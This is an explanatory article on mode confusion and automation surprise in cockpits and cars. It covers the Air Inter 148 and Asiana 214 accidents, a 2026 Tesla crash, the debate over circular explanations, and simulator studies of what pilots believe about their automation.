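# Mode confusion and automation surprise: operators' false beliefs about an automated system

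## What mode confusion and automation surprise are

Mode confusion is an operator's false belief about which setting of an automated system is active, or about what that setting does. Automation surprise is an event in which the system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. Most of the research is on airline cockpits, where both have contributed to fatal accidents. Both also occur with operating theatre equipment, cars and television remote controls, because these machines can behave in several ways and the user must keep track of which one applies.

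Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, describe an example from driving. Degani was on a highway on a rainy night. Traffic was moving at about 40 miles per hour, and he set the cruise control to that speed. The rain stopped and the traffic sped up, so he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for some ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten about the cruise control, and nothing in the car showed that it was engaged. The ramp ran downhill, then uphill into a curve and a busy intersection. He took his foot off the accelerator to let the car coast and slow down. When the speed fell to just below 40, the cruise control resumed and the car jolted forward. He lost control as the car sped into the intersection, which luckily was empty.

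### Mode, error, confusion, surprise

A mode is a setting of an automated system that determines how the system behaves and how it interprets the operator's inputs. Degani, Kirlik and Shafto (1995), in *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, put it more briefly as the system's "manner of behavior", and add that a machine can be in only one of its modes at a time. Where a machine has several components, each with modes of its own, its status is the whole list of modes active at that moment. Even the cruise control in Degani's car had more of these states than most drivers would guess. Andre and Degani distinguish five:

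| State of the cruise control | What sets the speed | How the car gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Off | The driver's foot | The driver switches it off |
| On, no speed set | The driver's foot | The driver switches it on |
| On, speed stored | The driver's foot | The driver brakes while it is engaged |
| Engaged but overridden | The driver's foot, down to the set speed | The driver presses the accelerator |
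| Engaged and active | The cruise control | The driver presses "set" or "resume", or the car slows to the set speed |

A mode error is an action that suits one mode but is taken while the system is in another. Degani made one when he lifted his foot to coast, which would have worked with the cruise control off. The cause was mode confusion, his false belief that the cruise control was off, and the jolt was the automation surprise. He lacked mode awareness, which means knowing the active mode, what it does and what will change it. Airlines often have pilots call out each mode change, but the FAA's advisory committee on airline training said in a recommendation that callouts are not the main concern. A pilot has to understand what a mode will do to the aircraft and which mode is likely to follow it.

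On the ramp, the error, the false belief and the surprise occurred together, but they do not always. If Degani had braked before the car slowed to 40, the cruise control would have disengaged, and he would have driven home without learning that he had been wrong. A mode error can also occur without a settled false belief. For example, a typist who knows that caps lock is on can still type a line of capitals out of habit.

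A fault can also surprise operators whose beliefs about the modes are correct. *Understanding Automation Surprise* (Trippe and Mauro, 2015) examined reports that US airline crews filed in 2012 with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a national database of incident reports. The automation had surprised the pilots in 234 of them, and the trigger could be identified in 213. Pilots' errors in operating the automation figured in 66% of those 213, while the trigger in 24% was apparently the automation itself or another technical system, though the reports rarely held enough detail to confirm a fault. In *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), a survey of 200 airline pilots, the share was far higher, with pilots naming a system malfunction among the causes of 63% of the 180 surprises they described. The paper interprets this as a sign that pilots misunderstood the system, because aircraft systems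 are very reliable. That may well be right, but a questionnaire cannot check it, so the true share of faults remains uncertain. The survey also found that pilots had about three surprises a year each, nearly all of them harmless. Neither study could count false beliefs that never led to a surprise, because those leave nothing to report.

### The automation in a cockpit and in a car

An airliner's path and speed depend on the angle of its control surfaces, which pitch and bank the aircraft, and on the thrust of its engines. The autopilot moves the control surfaces, and the autothrottle, which Airbus calls autothrust, sets the thrust. Each has its own modes, and one can be on while the other is off.

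Pilots tell these systems what to do in two ways. For immediate changes, such as a new heading from air traffic control, they use knobs and buttons on a panel at the front of the cockpit. For the flight as a whole, they program the flight management system, a computer that holds the planned route with its altitudes and speeds and can guide the aircraft from takeoff through landing. The two overlap, and Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, counted at least five methods of changing altitude alone. The crew must know how to enter, leave and recognise each one.

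Pilots are supposed to recognise them from the mode display, or flight mode annunciator. This is a set of short green and white text labels on the primary flight display, the screen in front of each pilot that also shows speed and altitude (see the diagram in Flight Safety Foundation, 2008). The US certification rule, *14 C.F.R. § 25.1329*, requires an indication of the current mode, armed modes (those waiting for some condition before they become active), transitions and reversions. It expressly rules out relying on the position of a selector switch. Degani's car would have failed that requirement because its switches stood in the same position whether the cruise control was merely on or was engaged and overridden, and it had no other indicator.

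Cars with partial driving automation have a simpler version of the same arrangement. One part of the system holds a chosen speed and slows down for the vehicle ahead, much as an autothrottle manages speed, and another steers to keep the car in its lane. The driver must supervise throughout and be ready to take over at any moment. The engineering body SAE International classes this as Level 2 on its scale of driving automation, which runs from 0 to 5. The two parts may switch on and off separately, so in some cars a driver who overpowers the steering turns off lane-keeping but leaves speed control running. The driver and the motor often turn the wheel together, which is a case of shared control, where operator and system jointly determine each action. Airline pilots train on each type of aircraft before they fly passengers in it, whereas most drivers get only a manual.

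### How the idea developed

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman included mode errors in his 1981 classification of action slips. Sarter and Woods quote his later method for producing them, which is to "change the rules" so that people must do the same thing differently in different modes. The early work dealt mostly with word processors and similar devices, which did nothing until the user acted. Users worked at their own pace and usually noticed a mistake soon after making it.

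*Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, a review by Sarter (2008), dates the first reports of mode errors on modern flight decks to the late 1980s. In those years, Earl Wiener followed crews at two US airlines for three years as they learned to fly the Boeing 757, then a highly automated aircraft. His report, *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989), found that pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed views on how automation affected their workload and errors. Wiener became known for summarizing their trouble in three questions heard in automated cockpits: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next?

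In a paper finalized in 1995, Sarter and Woods added a fourth question: how in the world did we get into that mode? The question reflects how devices had changed since the word processor. A flight management system may change mode because the pilot commands it, because the aircraft has reached a programmed altitude, or because the system is keeping the pilot from putting the aircraft into an unsafe state. A mode change that the operator did not directly command is called an indirect mode change. With older devices, an operator who had lost track of the mode still had to do something before any harm followed. Once systems change mode by themselves and then run unattended for long stretches, doing nothing can lead to harm, and the typical failure becomes not intervening.

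### What the false belief is about

In the same year, Degani and colleagues traced mode problems to three sources: misidentifying the current mode, failing to understand how it behaves, and failing to predict what the next mode change will bring. These correspond to false beliefs about which mode is active, what it does, and what will change it.

Operators most easily mistake the active mode when two modes look alike. Sarter and Woods describe an aircraft in which pilots enter either a rate of descent or an angle of descent in the same window. A descent of 2,500 feet per minute and one of 2.5 degrees look almost the same there but produce very different flight paths. Only a separate indication shows which one the system will fly.

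The other two kinds can occur with a mode called OPEN DESCENT, which Sarter and Woods discuss in connection with the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore. In this mode the engines go to idle and the autopilot holds the chosen speed by adjusting the aircraft's pitch, however steep a descent that requires. It ignores any altitude limits in the programmed route, so a pilot who knows the mode is active but relies on those limits is wrong about what the mode does. A pilot can select OPEN DESCENT deliberately by choosing a lower altitude and pulling a knob. But it also becomes active if the pilot chooses a lower altitude, without pulling the knob, while the aircraft is levelling off within 200 feet of its previous target. A pilot who doesn't know this is wrong about what will change the mode, and has no reason to watch the mode display when the change happens.

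Two more kinds of false belief fall outside this scheme or only partly inside it. One concerns who is in control. ICAO (2012), the United Nations' aviation agency, gives the example of a pilot who makes a manual input that would be right with the autopilot off, while the autothrust is still engaged in a mode that does not support it. The pilot believes they are flying the whole aircraft manually, but the autothrust still controls the thrust. "In control" can also mean responsible for the airplane, and the two senses are easy to confuse. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance from the US regulator, uses this second sense when it states that the pilot flying is always controlling the airplane, whether the automation is on or off. The pilot in ICAO's example was instead wrong about which systems were moving the controls at that moment.

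The remaining kind is a false belief about which functions the system has. A driver used to a car that slows for traffic may borrow one with plain cruise control and expect it to slow too. An ordinary mode display won't correct this belief, because "cruise on" would be accurate in either car.

### Wrong about the moment, or wrong about the machine

Another distinction applies across these kinds and matters more for remedies. Operators have a mental model, a set of working beliefs about how the system behaves, and combine it with information about what is happening now. Trippe and Mauro reason that a surprised pilot must have had either a wrong model or wrong information. In *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, Mauro concludes that a single approach to both cannot succeed. The remedy for a wrong model is better training, while pilots with wrong information need help in flight with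 finding, noticing and interpreting what the displays show.

Degani's cruise control example shows the difference between not knowing a system's state and misunderstanding how the system works. Andre and Degani prove that a driver with a complete and accurate model of the system, but no memory of its last change of state, could not have told what would happen after lifting their foot off the accelerator. The controls look the same whether the car will keep slowing or surge at 40. A dashboard light showing that the system was engaged might have helped this driver, but lessons in how cruise control works would not have. Another driver might see the light and know that the system is engaged, but believe that pressing the accelerator cancels it, as pressing the brake does. That driver would get the same jolt on the same ramp despite the light.

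Real cases are often harder to sort. The pilot at Bangalore may have known the rule about levelling off but not realised that the aircraft was within 200 feet of its target. Sarter and Woods lean towards that reading. In a simulator experiment, they also found that some pilots could explain a mode correctly afterwards but had not used that knowledge when they needed it. They call such knowledge inert, and it is a reason to doubt that training that only adds facts will help much.

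### Why a false belief about the assistant is different

People also hold false beliefs about things that aren't automated, as when a driver thinks a wet road is dry. Unlike the road, an automated assistant can respond to what its operator wants and can change its behavior to correct the operator's false beliefs. Much of what the operator believes about the assistant comes from watching what it does.

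Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, report that crews generally notice a misunderstanding when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than from the mode display. If people judge by behaviour, then behaviour that happens to fit a false belief will support it. For the ten miles that Degani drove with his foot on the accelerator, his car behaved just as it would have with the cruise control off, so each mile gave him a little more evidence for his false belief that it was off.

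The difficulty grows with systems that use intent inference, which means estimating what an operator wants from what the operator does. In silent compensation, such a system receives an input that makes sense only in another mode, works out the result the operator wanted, and delivers it without telling the operator. The correct result gives the operator one more reason to think that the other mode was active. To do better, the system would need a second-order model, an estimate of what the operator believes about the system itself. It could then reveal the mistake while there is still time to recover.

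## Working out from an accident what the operator believed

Accident investigators often have to estimate what an operator believed about a machine, sometimes after the operator has died. Nobody can observe a belief directly, and an action that looks senseless afterwards may have made sense given what the operator thought the system was doing. A careful investigation works in this order:

1. Establish from recorded data what the system did, including which modes were active and when they changed.
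2. List what the operator did and said, and what the displays showed at the time.
3. Ask which belief about the system would make those actions sensible.
4. Test that belief against its rivals. The operator's hand may have slipped, or their attention may have been elsewhere. They may have understood the system perfectly well and made a bad decision. And if the evidence for the belief is the operator's own account, that account may be self-serving.

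The belief comes third because an investigator who starts from a suspected belief can easily pick out the actions that fit it. Bayes' rule shows why rival explanations matter. Given the actions, the odds of one explanation over another are the odds beforehand multiplied by the probability of those actions under the first explanation and divided by their probability under the second. If both explanations predict an action equally well, that action leaves the odds unchanged, however well it fits the favoured explanation.

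### Air Inter 148: an angle entered as a rate

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg in cloud flew into a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) concentrates on the aircraft's descent at 3,300 feet per minute, when the approach called for about 800, and the crew's failure to correct it.

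The A320 had the kind of shared window that Sarter and Woods warned about. Pilots set vertical speed or descent angle with the same knob, and a separate button switched between the two modes. A descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33" and one of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3". In his approach briefing, the captain had correctly converted the slope on the chart to 3.3 degrees.

The commission first had to find out which mode was active. Fire had destroyed the tape of the main flight data recorder. A second recorder survived in part, but it did not store the mode, and neither pilot mentioned it on the voice recording. The investigators therefore simulated the last minutes of the flight in each mode and compared the results with the surviving data.

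Investigators found that a change of mode during the final turn, or as the descent began, would have jolted the control surfaces. The data showed no such jolt, so the mode had stayed the same since the turn began. They also found that angle mode could not reproduce the descent, because even the steepest angle the window could show, 9.9 degrees, gave only about 3,050 feet per minute.

The timing of a small bump in the data also suggested that the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode. When this autopilot starts a descent, it lowers the nose at a steady rate until the aircraft comes within a fixed margin of the target, then eases off, which leaves a bump. In vertical-speed mode the margin was 1,050 feet per minute, so the bump should have come at 3,300 − 1,050 = 2,250 feet per minute. In angle mode the margin was about 3.4 degrees at the aircraft's speed of 170 knots, so the bump should have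 come at 9.9 − 3.4 = 6.5 degrees, which at that speed is about 1,965 feet per minute. The recorded bump came at about 2,250 feet per minute. The commission concluded that the aircraft was "almost certainly" in vertical-speed mode.

The crew acted as if they thought the descent was normal. They began it at the right distance from the airport, 15 seconds after the controller cleared them. Neither pilot called out the mode, although company rules required it. They talked mostly about lining up with the runway, because the last turn had been too tight. Twenty-eight seconds before impact, the captain noticed that the speed was rising and extended the airbrakes without asking why. About 12 seconds later he said they would have to watch that the aircraft didn't descend, and the co-pilot's next call was about the alignment. The vertical speed indicator had been amber for about 40 seconds when they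 hit the mountain, and neither pilot had tried to pull up.

All of this makes sense if the captain thought he had commanded a 3.3-degree descent. He had also noticed and reacted to a steep descent seven weeks earlier, when he overrode the autopilot of another A320 as its rate of descent reached 5,000 feet per minute.

To test the rivals, the commission drew a tree. It divided the possible causes of the descent into two complementary groups, divided each of those again, and continued until it could rule a branch out or estimate how likely it was. These were the main candidates:

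| Explanation | What the captain believed | Evidence | Commission's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| He chose a fast descent, for example to get below the cloud | He was right about the mode and the rate | Nobody mentioned such a plan, and the crew knew about the high ground below | Highly improbable |
| He forgot to change mode, or pressed an identical button nearby | He thought angle mode was active | Pilots often made this error in training | Quite probable |
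| He entered "33" mechanically, from his briefing | He knew vertical-speed mode was active but didn't consider what the number meant there | The crew's attention was on the alignment | Quite probable |
| He spun the knob roughly and forgot to refine the setting | He knew the mode but not the value | He would have had to stop on 33 by chance | Possible, but not very probable |
| The mode button failed, or the system corrupted his setting | He thought the aircraft had accepted a correct command | Both kinds of fault had occurred on other A320s | Not very probable |

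Bayes' rule helps to explain these verdicts. Suppose a rough spin of the knob was equally likely to end on any of twenty settings. The chance of stopping on 33 would be one in twenty, whereas a captain who meant to enter the briefed figure would almost certainly have stopped there. That alone would favour a deliberate entry by about twenty to one. From reported incidents, the commission also estimated roughly how often each kind of failure occurred. Crews made this kind of mode error and missed it for some time about once in 100,000 flying hours, while a setting was corrupted about once in a million. The commission warned that such figures are unreliable because many incidents go unreported.

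The two explanations that the commission called quite probable are much harder to tell apart. Under either one, the aircraft would have been in vertical-speed mode with the number 33 entered, and the crew would have seen nothing wrong. Only one involves mode confusion, a false belief about which mode was active. In the other, the captain knew which mode was active but made a mode error by entering a number meant for a different one.

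The commission could not identify any scenario with certainty. It also could not show that the layout of the controls had caused the error, though its search for similar events gave the idea some support. It found at least two earlier incidents of the same confusion, in different countries, that neither the manufacturer nor the certification authorities had known about. At least one airline had already forbidden its crews to use angle mode. But 50 flights and 20 simulator sessions during certification had revealed no mode errors that observers blamed on the cockpit's design. The surviving documents do not show for certain which modes those crews had used.

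Later accounts can make the finding sound firmer than it was. The FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, a summary of the accident, states that the investigators thought the mode error "highly probable", although elsewhere it gives their actual wording. The safety measures that followed are also weak evidence of what this captain believed. A month after the crash, the French authorities warned airlines about confusing the two modes, and Airbus later changed the window to show "-3300". But the Commission of Investigation (1993) explained that it had erred on the side of safety in its recommendations and had not simply followed its ranking of the scenarios.

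### Asiana 214: a speed that nobody was holding

On 6 July 2013, Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777, came in too low and too slow at San Francisco and hit a seawall short of the runway. Three passengers died. The pilots survived, and investigators knew which modes had been active.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the aircraft was well above its proper path five nautical miles from the runway. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew has selected. That altitude was above the aircraft, so the aircraft began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In response, the autothrottle changed to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed.

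HOLD has a sensible purpose. Cox, who led the NTSB's flight operations work in this investigation, explains that pilots of older models had to disengage the autothrottle to adjust the thrust temporarily. With HOLD, the autothrottle detects that the pilot has moved the levers and lets the pilot control them.

The pilot flying was therefore wrong about the automation twice in quick succession. He noticed the climb at once because the aircraft was visibly doing the wrong thing. The change to HOLD, an indirect mode change, had no visible effect at first. The aircraft was too high and had speed to spare, so a working autothrottle would also have left the engines at idle. The difference appeared only when the speed fell enough that a working autothrottle would have added thrust.

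The crew's behaviour makes sense if they thought the autothrottle was still controlling the speed. The NTSB's statement of probable cause, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, includes the pilot's "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control". The word "unintended" implies a conclusion about his beliefs, that he did not know what moving the levers would do.

A slip of the hand is an unlikely explanation, since pulling the levers to idle is an ordinary way to descend faster. A correct belief followed by a bad decision doesn't fit this stage of the approach either, because a pilot who knew that nothing was controlling the speed would have had every reason to add thrust as the speed fell. That explanation fits the end of the approach better. The NTSB also blamed the crew for delaying a go-around (abandoning the landing) after they realised that the aircraft was too low and too slow,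 and a false belief about the autothrottle cannot explain that delay.

Inattention is harder to rule out, and the NTSB included inadequate monitoring of airspeed in the probable cause. A crew that never looked at the airspeed would have let it fall whatever they believed about the autothrottle. But the false belief may be the reason they didn't look. The Air Inter commission observed that operators check a system less often when they trust it, and a pilot who thinks the autothrottle is controlling the speed can attend to other things. The two explanations probably describe parts of the same failure. It is still uncertain whether the pilots actively thought that the autothrottle was holding the speed or didn't think about it.

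GBH (2014) reported the airline's argument that the pilots "reasonably believed" the autothrottle would keep the aircraft fast enough to land safely. This account needs some caution, because Asiana contended that the design was flawed and so had an interest in the pilots' mistake seeming reasonable. However, evidence that does not depend on the word of the airline or the crew supports it. The Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014) reported that an NTSB board member, a former airline pilot, had noted that the same autothrottle had confused other pilots. The NTSB also found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described the system inadequately, which made a mode error more likely. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014) reported that Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, concluded that the crew had relied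 too much on systems whose interactions they did not fully understand.

### Katy, Texas: a recorded input and an unknown belief

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove off the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and into a house, killing a woman inside. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report released on 15 July, the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's partial driving automation, and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The street had a 30 mph limit and ended at a junction where drivers have to turn right. The car went straight on and was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed.

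The driver told police that self-driving was on. Fortune (2026) contrasted that statement with the NTSB's finding that he had overridden it, but the two are compatible. Degani's cruise control was engaged and overridden at the same time, and the NTSB describes the Tesla in much the same way. Even if the driver's statement was true, it doesn't show what he thought the car would do while he was pressing the pedal.

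At least four explanations fit what investigators have released:

- He meant to press the brake. That would be a slip or a false belief about the pedal, and it need not involve any confusion about the automation.
- He thought the car would go on steering and braking for him with the accelerator down. That would be mode confusion about what overriding the system does.
- He knew he had taken control of the speed and chose to drive fast.
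- He was ill or otherwise unable to control his foot.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Tesla's head of AI wrote on social media that the accelerator was still down after the crash. That fits the first explanation well, because someone who thinks they are braking will keep pressing, but it also fits the last. According to the police report, the driver was not drunk and was cooperating, which makes alcohol an unlikely cause but does little to show which of the four explanations is right.

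The driver's own account can't settle the matter. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports, citing the sheriff's office, that he told deputies he was using a driving assistance system at the time. He said this before the manslaughter charge of 1 July, which Covering Katy reported, so it deserves more weight than anything he says as a defendant. But anyone who has just been in a fatal crash has a reason to blame the car.

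Nobody has established what the driver believed. The preliminary report gives no probable cause and does not discuss his beliefs, and as of 6 August 2026 the NTSB's page on the crash still contained only that report. Calling the crash a case of mode confusion, or ruling mode confusion out because his foot was on the accelerator, would skip the third and fourth steps.

### The objection that these labels explain any accident

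Some researchers doubt that this kind of diagnosis explains anything. In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argue that their field relies on everyday notions that only look scientific. Their main example is complacency, the idea that operators of reliable automation stop paying attention. They say that such notions replace one label with another instead of breaking the problem into measurable parts, that no evidence can prove them wrong, and that people stretch them to situations they were never meant to cover.

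"Mode confusion" and "loss of awareness" can both be circular explanations of an accident. For example, someone might say that a crew flew into a mountain because they had lost awareness of the mode, when the only evidence for the loss is that they flew into the mountain. Hindsight makes this easy to miss. Once investigators know which display mattered, they can always find that the crew failed to take it in, so every accident will seem to involve a loss of awareness.

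During the Air Inter flight, the amber indicator was one small signal among many, and both pilots were busy with the alignment. To anyone who knows how the flight ended, it seems the most important thing in the cockpit. The pilots had about 220 hours on the A320 between them, and the commission thought it possible that neither had ever seen that warning. Saying that they lost awareness of the descent rate only restates the fact that they didn't react to it.

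Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). They cite a large body of experiments in which researchers measured these states through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports. They argue that awareness is distinct from performance, so it is more than another name for a bad result, and that the concept makes predictions that can turn out wrong. In Degani's drive, for example, he drove well for ten miles while wrong about whether the cruise control was on, and a passenger could have discovered the mistake by asking him before anything went wrong.

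The reply succeeds as a defence of the concepts, because an experimenter can measure a belief before the outcome is known. It gives much less support to a conclusion about a particular crew, since nobody measured what they believed during the flight. Each such conclusion needs its own evidence, and the more specific it is, the better it can be tested. The simulations could have disproved the claim that the Air Inter captain entered an angle in vertical-speed mode, by showing that angle mode was active. That result would not have disproved the vaguer claim that the crew lost awareness, and probably no other result would have either.

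### What would count against the diagnosis

Several kinds of evidence could refute a diagnosis of mode confusion if the diagnosis states which mode was active, what the operator wrongly believed about it, and what someone with that belief would do next.

A remark or callout can show that the operator knew the mode. If the Air Inter captain had said "vertical speed" as he began the descent, it would be very hard to argue that he thought he was in angle mode. The airline required callouts that might have supplied this evidence, but the crew did not make them. A record of button presses would also have helped. Pressing the wrong button would suggest that he was trying to change mode, while pressing nothing would fit both forgetting to change it and choosing not to.

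Later actions can also count against a supposed belief, because people who hold a false belief should keep acting on it until something contradicts it. If the Asiana pilot had pushed the thrust levers forward by hand as the speed began to fall, that would have suggested he knew the autothrottle was no longer moving them. In Katy, it would help to know how suddenly the pedal went down, whether the driver tried to steer or brake at the end of the street, and whether he had pressed the accelerator with self-driving engaged on earlier drives. If he had long done so without trouble, a simple pedal mix-up would be less likely, though that would not show what he expected the car to do at the junction.

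Operators' accounts are most useful when investigators record them before the operators learn what the data show. If an account includes a detail whose importance the operator could not have known, and the data later confirm that detail, the account is stronger evidence than one that only matches the published findings. Operators can still misremember, and one who sincerely reports having trusted the automation may be reconstructing that belief from the outcome.

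The Air Inter commission suggested studying the use of protected video recordings in the cockpit, because no recorder had captured what the displays showed or what the pilots did with their hands. Video could have shown whether the captain reached for the mode button, but not what he thought the number 33 meant. Researchers can learn more about that by putting other pilots in the same situation in a simulator and asking them, before they know how the flight ends, what they expect.

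## Testing what pilots believe about their automation

Researchers use simulators to test whether a pilot knows a particular fact about the automation, by staging an event that a pilot who knows the fact would handle differently from one who doesn't. They ask the pilot to predict what the system will do, watch how the pilot responds, and then ask for an explanation. The choice of event matters most, because if pilots would act the same way with either belief, their actions don't show which one they hold.

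Sarter and Woods used this method in the experiment where they found inert knowledge. Twenty airline pilots each flew for an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on it and had no hours in such cockpits. An instructor sat in the other seat and also acted as the air traffic controller. An observer recorded each pilot's actions on a sheet that already listed the ways the flight was likely to go.

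The researchers built events around areas where they knew, from an earlier survey and from watching training, that pilots had trouble. For example, the instructor set a pointer on the engine display to one thrust value while the flight computer held another, and the pilot had to say which one the autothrottle would follow. When an event would have taken too long to simulate, they described it and asked what the pilot would do. They asked most of these questions at quiet moments and left the simulation running, so that pilots had to use their knowledge mid-flight.

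### Aborting a takeoff at 40 knots

Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how to abort at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle moves the throttles forward to takeoff thrust, and if the pilot pulls them back, it pushes them forward again. At 64 knots it changes to a mode labelled THR HOLD, in which the throttles stay where the pilot puts them. A pilot who aborts at 40 knots therefore has to disconnect the autothrottle as well as pull the throttles back. At 80 knots, pulling them back would be enough, so a question about 80 knots would not have shown who knew about the mode change.

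Sixteen of the 20 pilots said they would pull the throttles back, reverse the thrust and brake manually, but did not mention the autothrottle. Someone describing a procedure aloud may skip a step they would carry out in practice, so the researchers then asked directly about disconnecting the autothrottle. Even with that hint, only three of the 16 realised they had left something out. Two more were unsure and said they would hold the throttles back by hand, just in case. Sarter and Woods doubted that these two would do so, because a pilot who doesn't understand the autothrottle is unlikely to see the need.

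The other four immediately said they would disconnect the autothrottle. One of them thought this was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen if the autothrottle stayed connected. That pilot would have passed a test that scored only the action. Of the 20 pilots, 13 did not understand how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff, and three more understood but did not apply their knowledge.

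The pilot of Asiana 214 apparently expected the autothrottle to add thrust when it would not. Most of these pilots made the opposite mistake, expecting the throttles to stay back when the autothrottle would advance them.

### Mode labels, approaches and a lost signal

The mode display lets pilots check that the autothrottle is going through its sequence, but only if they know what it should show. Sarter and Woods asked the pilots to predict the labels during the takeoff roll. Five named both N1 (the autothrottle is setting takeoff thrust) and THR HOLD, twelve named one of the two, and three named neither. Only one pilot could give the full sequence of mode indications.

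Pilots were also unsure when go-around mode becomes available. On this aircraft, it becomes available below 2,000 feet if the autothrottle is armed. Five pilots knew the altitude, and eight knew there was an altitude limit but not what it was. Three thought the mode became available when the aircraft captured the glideslope, the radio beam that marks the descent path to the runway, and four didn't know.

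Approach mode guides the aircraft along the glideslope and a second beam that marks the runway's centreline. The researchers asked how to leave this mode if a controller ordered a change of heading and altitude because of other traffic. Pilots could do it in three ways:

- press the go-around buttons on the throttles
- switch off the autopilot and both flight directors, which show steering guidance on the display
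- retune a navigation radio

Three pilots knew all three methods, three knew two, and seven knew none. The remaining seven suggested at least one method that would work and at least one that would not, such as pressing the approach button again. In their discussion, Sarter and Woods say 14 pilots suggested an ineffective method, perhaps because they included the seven who knew no effective one. With another aircraft close by, a pilot would have no time to find a working method by trial and error.

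During the final descent, the researchers switched off the glideslope signal at about 3,000 feet. The aircraft kept descending at the same rate, but the glideslope indicator and flight director guidance disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. Nobody timed them precisely, but Sarter and Woods concluded that removing information from a display may be a poor way to signal a fault.

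They reported that 54% of pilots could say what the loss would lead to, and that 15% knew how its effects would differ below 1,500 feet, where the autopilots would disengage. Those percentages cannot both come from 20 pilots, but they match seven and two out of 13, so some pilots were probably not asked these questions.

### What experience improved

Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with routine work such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. Experience in service helped with some other tasks:

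| Difficulty | Pilots finishing training (of 6) | Experienced pilots (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Could not program a temporary descent to avoid traffic | 5 | 0 |
| Forgot at least once to engage a mode after entering a target | 5 | 2 |
| Did not know what happens if the selected climb rate is too high | 6 | 5 |
| Had trouble using the programmed route to fly out along a radio bearing | 6 | 7 |
| Engaged approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude | 3 | 5 |

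A pilot who forgets to engage a mode usually finds out soon, because the aircraft does not go where it should. Pilots flying in service get many chances to learn from that mistake but few to abort a takeoff at 40 knots, and Sarter and Woods saw no major difference between the two groups on the aborted takeoff. They also saw no major difference in predicting mode labels or leaving approach mode. The last row of the table covers the eight pilots who were surprised when the aircraft did not start its descent, but the groups are too small to show whether experience helped.

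Pilots can also fail to notice gaps in their knowledge, because they can do most of their work with a few familiar methods. After the flight, one said, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods found more problems than they had expected from earlier surveys in which pilots rated their own understanding. This is a reason to test pilots' beliefs rather than ask them how well they understand the system.

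Even if the 20 pilots had been a random sample, 16 wrong answers would only place the true rate between about 56% and 94% (95% confidence interval). But they were volunteers, whom the researchers found through notices and an airline's training department. The 64-knot threshold also belongs to one aircraft type from the 1980s. We therefore cannot use the experiment to estimate how many of today's pilots would mishandle an early abort. It does show that qualified pilots can fly an aircraft for hundreds of hours and still hold false beliefs about it, especially about situations they rarely meet.

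### False labels on the mode display

Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens ran a similar test on the Boeing 747-400 and published it in 2007. They added eye tracking, which records where people look and for how long. Mumaw described the set-up in *What's it doing now?* (2000), before the team had analysed the data. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines each flew a one-hour simulator flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles, with an experimenter acting as the second pilot. After the flight, the pilots took a test of how well they understood the automation.

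Three times during the flight, the researchers made the mode display show a false label while the aircraft behaved as before. Two of the labels were for the pitch mode, which governs climbs and descents, and one was for the autothrottle. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), a report for the FAA, found that between 10 and 12 of the 20 pilots looked at each false label, but only one pilot, early in the descent, noticed that a label was wrong.

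This test was artificial, because everything else in the cockpit was normal and pilots have little reason to suspect that the mode display is wrong. But the flight also included an event in which the label was correct and the mode affected the descent. During the cruise, the pilots had to enter a new cruising altitude in the flight computer. The aircraft then changed to a mode called VNAV ALT, in which it does not begin to descend at the planned point unless the pilot takes an extra step.

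In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman (2023) report that four of the 20 pilots made sure the aircraft was in the right mode before it reached the descent point. Nine of the other 16 looked at the VNAV ALT label and did nothing about it.

A false belief among pilots could explain this. Boeing researchers wrote in a 2004 report, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, that some pilots wrongly thought all vertical navigation modes take their altitude targets from the programmed flight plan. A pilot who believed that could read "VNAV ALT" correctly and still expect the aircraft to descend on schedule. But a pilot who saw "VNAV" and did not take in the rest could behave the same way.

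Mumaw and Billman leave both explanations open. The 2007 study found gaps in the pilots' understanding of the more complex modes, so careless reading is probably not the whole explanation. Sarter and Woods had found similar gaps among pilots of the 737-300. Its flight computer could fly two types of programmed descent. Only nine of the 20 pilots knew how it held the target speed in one type, and only eight knew how it did so in the other.

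### Why looking is not understanding

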